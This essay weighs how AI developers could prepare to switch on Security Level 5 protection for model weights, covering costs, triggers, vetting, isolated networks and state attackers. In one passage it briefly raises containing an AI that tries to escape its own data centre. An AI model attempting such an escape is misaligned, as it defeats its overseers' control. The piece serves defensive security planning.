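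That side includes security engineers from the leading developers, government specialists and data centre operators. A separate executive group, which includes decision-makers from the AI companies and chip suppliers, gives advice and looks for obstacles. Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey, Anthropic's Jason Clinton and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA). They add that the people named do not necessarily endorse the draft. None of the companies that helped to write the standard has promised to meet it.

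The group's stated aim is to create the option of activating Security Level 5 (SL5) later. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, estimates that activation would take three to six months from the decision, while the draft standard gives six months. The Institute's page also predicts that, without a special effort, the industry will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

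The six-month estimate may be optimistic for a developer that starts from a low security level. The first draft covers only the slow items. Later versions will add the ordinary controls of a high-security organisation, based on a US Defense Department standard called Impact Level 6. A developer at SL3 that had built every slow item in the draft would still need to put most of those controls in place, so the estimate is of little use until the developer is most of the way to SL4.

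### A proposal for a national programme

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP, would give the US government the leading role. The White House would coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments and the intelligence agencies for two to three years. The NSA would share ways of auditing AI companies' code, and the military research agency DARPA would fund tools that rewrite insecure software or prove mathematically that a program works as intended. The government would also release anti-tamper technology it has not yet shared, and might hold a reserve of critical AI components, modelled on the national oil reserve.

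Nevo wants the government to develop these tools without necessarily deploying them, and argues that this does not in itself slow AI progress. That is mostly right about the tools, but spending a year preparing for SL5 takes security engineers away from fixing current weaknesses, and a company at SL3 may need them more for that.

The programme's small pilot sites are the part most relevant to a capability jump. They would run finished models but not train large new ones. They would let engineers test equipment, train staff and serve government customers, and would also be "emergency" locations for models found after training to need strong protection. A developer with access to such a site could protect a dangerous model and still run it. If a 2-terabyte model needs about ten chips per copy, a pilot with 1,000 chips could run around 100 copies. That is far too few for a public service but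 enough for some research or for a group of defenders.

The two plans differ in who decides when to activate the upgrade. The Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 when they choose. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale sites and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Companies have reasons to dislike moving their most valuable asset into a building they don't own. But a government owner would not compete for customers, so it would have less reason to delay activation.

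### What can stand ready and what has to be in use

Some parts of SL5 keep well when nobody uses them. Others exist only as things that people do, so a developer can't store them.

| Part of the path | What the developer can prepare | What works only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Shielded rooms, double-door entrances, protected cable routes | Guards who answer alarms in time; keeping phones and cameras out |
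| Chips | Built-in identity keys, memory isolation, encrypted links | Testing and signing every program; checking what the chips are running |
| Contracts | Suppliers' security terms, priority orders, bookings with attack teams | Inspecting parts as they arrive |
| Staff | Background checks, access agreements | Working in pairs; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| Network | Isolated cabling, hardware caps on outgoing data | Research tools that work inside it; regular attempts to smuggle data out |

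The developer can use a shielded site for ordinary work and impose the strict rules later, which spreads the cost of the building. But people who came and went under the looser rules could have planted a device in the walls or the equipment. The developer would have to either inspect everything before activation or control visitors strictly from the first day of construction. Controlling visitors is cheaper. Guards also need to practice responding to alarms. The rules for intelligence facilities that Thiergart and colleagues borrow give guards 5 minutes to respond where secret material is out in the open, and 15 where it is locked away.

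Chip features are easy to leave switched off until they are needed, provided that the chips have them and the software that uses them is ready. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that ties model weights to approved machines. The scheme's public demonstration used made-up evidence of the hardware's identity instead of evidence from real chips. A developer that planned to rely on such a scheme would want to see it work on its own machines long before an emergency.

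Contracts cost little to hold and could save a developer months of waiting for scarce specialists after a capability jump. A contract with the government has extra value because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, government contractors can use a programme of trusted chip factories and buy network encryption devices certified to a higher standard than private companies can get.

A developer that vets staff in advance would have to keep rescreening them. Under the draft, it would do so every 18 months in the lowest of the five tiers and every 13 months in the highest. A reserve of 100 people in the top tier would therefore need about 92 rescreenings a year, even if the developer never activated SL5. From the start, those people would also have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions on work after they leave. Some would refuse, or resign after a year of rules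 that seemed to serve no purpose.

The reserve also has to be larger than it first appears, because only people in the top tier may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. Staffing one such area around the clock would take 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. Privacy law may limit the monitoring. The draft lists California and Illinois as places where monitoring may not be feasible, and most leading US developers are based in California.

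The network takes the most practice, because researchers would have to learn to write code in one place, send it for testing and signing, and see it run in another. Installing spare cabling in advance doesn't give them that practice. Monitoring software also needs time under the new rules, since it can't recognise unusual behaviour until it has recorded some weeks of normal behaviour.

A developer can deal with most of this by permanently keeping a small part of its work at the higher level, so that activation means expanding a system that already works. A team of 30 training small models inside the isolated network would find the broken tools, give the monitoring a baseline and keep the guards in practice. The pilot sites in Nevo's plan would do the same for the industry, since government customers would use them every day.

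### What triggers each stage

Different stages need different amounts of notice, so one trigger can't serve them all.

Tests of current models come too late to trigger work on buildings and chip features. If an upgrade takes 21 months and scores double every three months, a developer would have to act when its model succeeded on only one task in 320. The sensible trigger for this stage is the decision to keep training frontier models, so a developer that intends to be at the frontier in three years can start ordering now.

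Tests become useful as alarms for the later stages. If activation takes six months and scores double every three, the alarm has to go off at a quarter of the dangerous score, or 10% for a capability that is dangerous at 40%. IAPS puts the doubling time of model performance at four months, which would raise the alarm level to 14%. A developer could easily tell either score from luck on a test of 200 tasks.

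If OpenAI's first "High" rating, in February 2026, had triggered a six-month activation, the company would have finished at about the time it found that Astra might be "Critical". A 21-month upgrade triggered by the same rating would run until late 2027.

Whether activation takes three months or six also matters. If activation starts one month into a four-month training run, a three-month activation would finish with the run, while a six-month one would leave the new model exposed for three months after training ends.

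The draft standard protects models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization", so each developer sets its own trigger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects to this arrangement because AI has no agreed way to identify a dangerous model, whereas nuclear sites fall into hazard categories with fixed safeguards. Under the proposal, federal agencies and the national laboratories would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with matching safeguards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. IAPS likewise wants the intelligence agencies to track signs that AI is nearing dangerous thresholds and to tie them to agreed responses. Its examples are export controls and automated cyber defence, but activating a secure site would also fit.

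Agreement on thresholds would help because people with different interests can reasonably disagree about when to act on the same evidence. Suppose that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, that successful thefts happen at a rate (λ) of 0.4 a year, and that working under SL5 costs the developer $50 million a month. Delaying a six-month activation by one month would raise the chance of theft before it is complete from 18% to 21%, which adds about $270 million to the expected loss if the model is dangerous. Activating now is therefore worthwhile for the developer once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 19%. If the harm to everyone else is ten times as large, activation is worthwhile for society at about 2%. A company and a regulator using these different thresholds could argue for months even if both had calculated correctly.

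### What a shorter upgrade is worth

With λ at 0.4 and no warning, cutting the upgrade from 24 months to 6 lowers the chance of theft from 55% to 18%. At a 20% chance that the model needs the higher level, the break-even rule becomes:

cost of preparation < 0.20 × (0.55 − 0.18) × loss from a theft

The right-hand side is about 7.4% of the loss, so preparation is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 13.5 times the cost of preparation. If the slow parts cost $1 billion more than a developer would otherwise have spent, the loss has to exceed about $13.5 billion.

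The result depends on how long the upgrade would have taken without preparation.

| Upgrade without preparation | Chance of theft | Chance with six-month activation | Loss needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 28% | 18% | 49 |
| 21 months | 50% | 18% | 16 |
| 24 months | 55% | 18% | 13.5 |
| 33 months | 67% | 18% | 10 |

The first row matters to anyone who expects AI agents and crash construction to speed up security work. Preparation would save only four months, and be hard to justify, if a developer could do the whole upgrade in 10 months when the need arose, but the 10-month estimate assumed that chips with the right features were already for sale. Getting those features designed is itself preparation, and probably the hardest part for a crash programme to replace.

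Securing everything early would remove the whole 55% theft risk, while preparing upgrades in advance removes about two-thirds of it and leaves 18%. If there is a 20% chance that SL5 will be needed, removing that last 18% is worthwhile only if the loss from theft exceeds about 28 times the extra cost of running under SL5 before anyone knows that a model needs it.

Suppose that the slow parts cost $300 million and that running under SL5 early costs $700 million in lost productivity. Preparation is then worthwhile above a loss of about $4 billion, and full early security becomes the better choice above about $19 billion. If the two costs are swapped, preparation alone is never the best choice, and a developer does best either to secure everything early or to do nothing. The two-stage path is therefore attractive only if the disruptive part is expensive compared with the slow part. It probably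 is, given what RAND's experts and Thiergart say about productivity, but nobody has published figures for either cost.

Nevo's full-scale programme is harder to justify because it would cost tens of billions of dollars. If it cost $30 billion and served one developer with a 20% chance of needing it, the loss from a theft would have to exceed about $400 billion to justify the spending. If five developers with the same chance of need and the same possible loss shared the sites, the threshold would fall to about $80 billion per theft. Much of the money would also buy computing power that somebody wants anyway, so the extra cost of the security is smaller. The pilots cost far less and would deliver a good part of the benefit, which is a reason to fund them without waiting for a decision on the rest.

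### Six months is still a long time

If an attacker is already inside and needs ten days to steal the weights, a six-month activation gives them 18 times as long as they need. Preparation doesn't help against such an attacker, so developers would still need holding measures. The table combines the two, and its lower rows add the 20% chance that a spy is already in place.

| Assumptions | 24-month upgrade | 6-month activation |
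|---|---|---|
| No holding measures | 55% | 18% |
| Holding measures halve λ | 33% | 10% |
| Possible spy, no holding measures | 64% | 35% |
| Possible spy, holding measures halve λ | 46% | 28% |
| Possible spy, λ halved, a search finds the spy half the time | 40% | 19% |

With a possible spy, a prepared developer that takes no holding measures has a 35% chance of losing the weights, not much lower than the 40% for an unprepared developer that does everything else well. Combining preparation with the other measures lowers the risk to 19%, about half of which comes from a spy the search missed.

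The shorter wait also makes holding measures easier to sustain. Few companies would keep a model off the market, or cut its traffic sharply, for two years. Six months is still much longer than the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026, but it is at least a comparable sacrifice. Good holding measures make preparation less valuable because they leave less risk to remove. With λ at 0.2 during the wait, the loss has to exceed about 21 times the cost, instead of 13.5, for preparation to be worthwhile.

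### How the path can fail

Preparations decay as staff leave, contracts lapse, and suppliers replace the parts that engineers tested. A site designed for a 2-terabyte model may be too small for the model that eventually needs it, or its data cap may be set wrongly. If there were only a 70% chance that everything still worked, and the developer otherwise had to start a 24-month upgrade from scratch, the loss would have to exceed 19 times the cost of preparation to justify preparing.

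Most failures would be partial and would delay the upgrade, as would arguments about whether the trigger had fired. The next table shows the total time from the jump to the day the new security level works, compared with 24 months for an unprepared upgrade.

| Time until the new level works | Chance of theft | Loss needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 11 |
| 6 months | 18% | 13.5 |
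| 9 months | 26% | 17 |
| 12 months | 33% | 23 |
| 18 months | 45% | 50 |

A developer that argued for three months and then found that a third of its preparations no longer worked could easily take a year to upgrade, twice the six months it had prepared for. It would still be better off than an unprepared developer.

Competition is the most likely reason for putting off activation. Anthropic dropped its promise to reach SL4 unilaterally partly because of what its rivals might do, and a prepared developer would face the same pressure when it had to accept SL5's restrictions. Preparation makes it harder for the company to claim that the upgrade is impossible, but it doesn't reduce the pressure from rivals. It may even make delay more tempting, since a company that can activate in six months can always plan to start next quarter.

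Governments could change this by rewarding security or requiring it. Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. These rewards are well timed, because developers want both while building new sites, which is when shielding is cheapest to add. They would do less to make a developer activate SL5 once a site was running, unless the government could withdraw the cheap power. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the security of the leading labs should be a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. RAND studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, for lessons that might apply to AI, and warned that overly strict rules could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and harm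 US competitiveness. Rules that applied only after a trigger was met would reduce these harms, because most models would never meet it.

### Training across several sites

A developer that spreads a training run over several data centres might be unable to activate SL5 even if it wanted to. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether such a run can work under their standard.

The difficulty is the size of the updates that sites exchange during training to keep their copies of the model synchronized. Each update contains roughly one number per weight, so an uncompressed update to a 2-terabyte model is about 2 terabytes. Any connection that can carry these updates quickly can carry the weights away just as quickly. Under RAND's example cap of 5% of the model's size per year, one uncompressed update would use up 20 years of allowance.

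The draft gives one example, which it calls speculative, of training with updates carried between sites on encrypted drives. It is a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which the sites exchange updates once a day. Ordinary training exchanges updates far more often than couriers could deliver them. Encrypted links between sites might be an alternative, but the draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can be made safe against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

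A developer that has spread its chips over four regions therefore can't switch on SL5 for training in six months. It would have to gather enough chips in one building, which takes years, or find a new training method. It could still switch on SL5 for running the model that caused the alarm and train the successor under weaker protection, but the successor is likely to be worth more. So the choice between one large site and several smaller ones affects security years later, although developers probably base it mainly on where they can get power.

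### Can anything stop a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, and other security specialists agree. They argue that if a government makes stealing a file one of its top few priorities, nobody can reliably protect that file for two years while people use it every day. Such a government can bribe or threaten staff, tamper with equipment before it arrives, and keep trying. On this view, governments and companies would do more good by spending the money on preparing for the harm that follows a theft, for example by fixing software flaws that a stolen model could exploit.

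The sceptics have a good case against promising that SL5 would prevent theft, but a weaker one against the claim that it would make theft less likely. Suppose that SL5 gave the weights about four chances in five of surviving two years of top-priority attacks (a λ of about 0.1). A developer that activated it after six months would face a 30% chance of theft over two years, compared with 55% without preparation. Preparation could still be worthwhile, but the loss from theft would have to exceed about 20 times the cost of preparing, instead of 13.5 times if SL5 always prevented theft.

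Making theft harder also limits how many developers an attacker can target. Even a leading cyber power can run only a handful of top-priority operations. If a standard operation is no longer enough to steal the weights, the attacker has to give up something else to go after them, and it can't go after every developer at once. Delaying a theft also reduces what the thief gains. If the computing power needed to match a model halves every eight months, then after a year's delay the thief could train a model as good as the stolen one with only about a third as much computing power as before.

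Thiergart made a similar argument in a 2025 talk, saying that defenders can certainly make attacks much more expensive. She applied the same reasoning to an AI that tries to escape from its own data centre. She thought that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

The sceptics' other objection seems stronger. They expect companies to reject the hardest requirements, such as complete isolation and trusted suppliers, and call cheaper substitutes equivalent. In a mild example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before it had to meet it. False confidence could be worse than an admitted weakness, because a developer that wrongly believed it had SL5 might stop its holding measures and run its most dangerous models more widely.

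The best protection against this is testing by people with no stake in the result. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA carry out real attacks on important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and employees' login details. The company would then have to fix serious findings quickly. Developers would find it much harder to dispute a successful theft of their weights than an auditor's interpretation of a definition.

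### Progress in 2026

Besides its draft standard and planned prototype data centre, the Task Force has been building proofs of concept and advising developers, according to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*. Anthropic has prototypes of isolated working environments. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the US intelligence services, in OpenAI's case reportedly from the CIA. Hiring experienced counter-espionage staff is useful preparation because they can set up vetting and monitoring early, and it is hard to do in a hurry.

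The expensive parts have progressed less. In May, IAPS was still recommending that the government launch a small secure pilot for running models, to find out whether the advanced measures were feasible and what they cost. No agency appears to have announced funding for such a pilot since then, or for the full-scale sites in Nevo's plan. No chipmaker appears to have publicly committed to all the features in the draft standard.

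The leading developers also start with weaker security than the plans assume. On 4 December the Financial Times reported security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the ratings' precision, but Anthropic's own August report had already put state attackers out of scope. In the same coverage, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk.

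By the earlier estimates, a developer that began the whole upgrade in December 2026, using chips already on the market, would finish around September 2028. If it needed chip features that nobody has designed yet, it would finish around September 2029, only a few months before the Task Force's target period ends.
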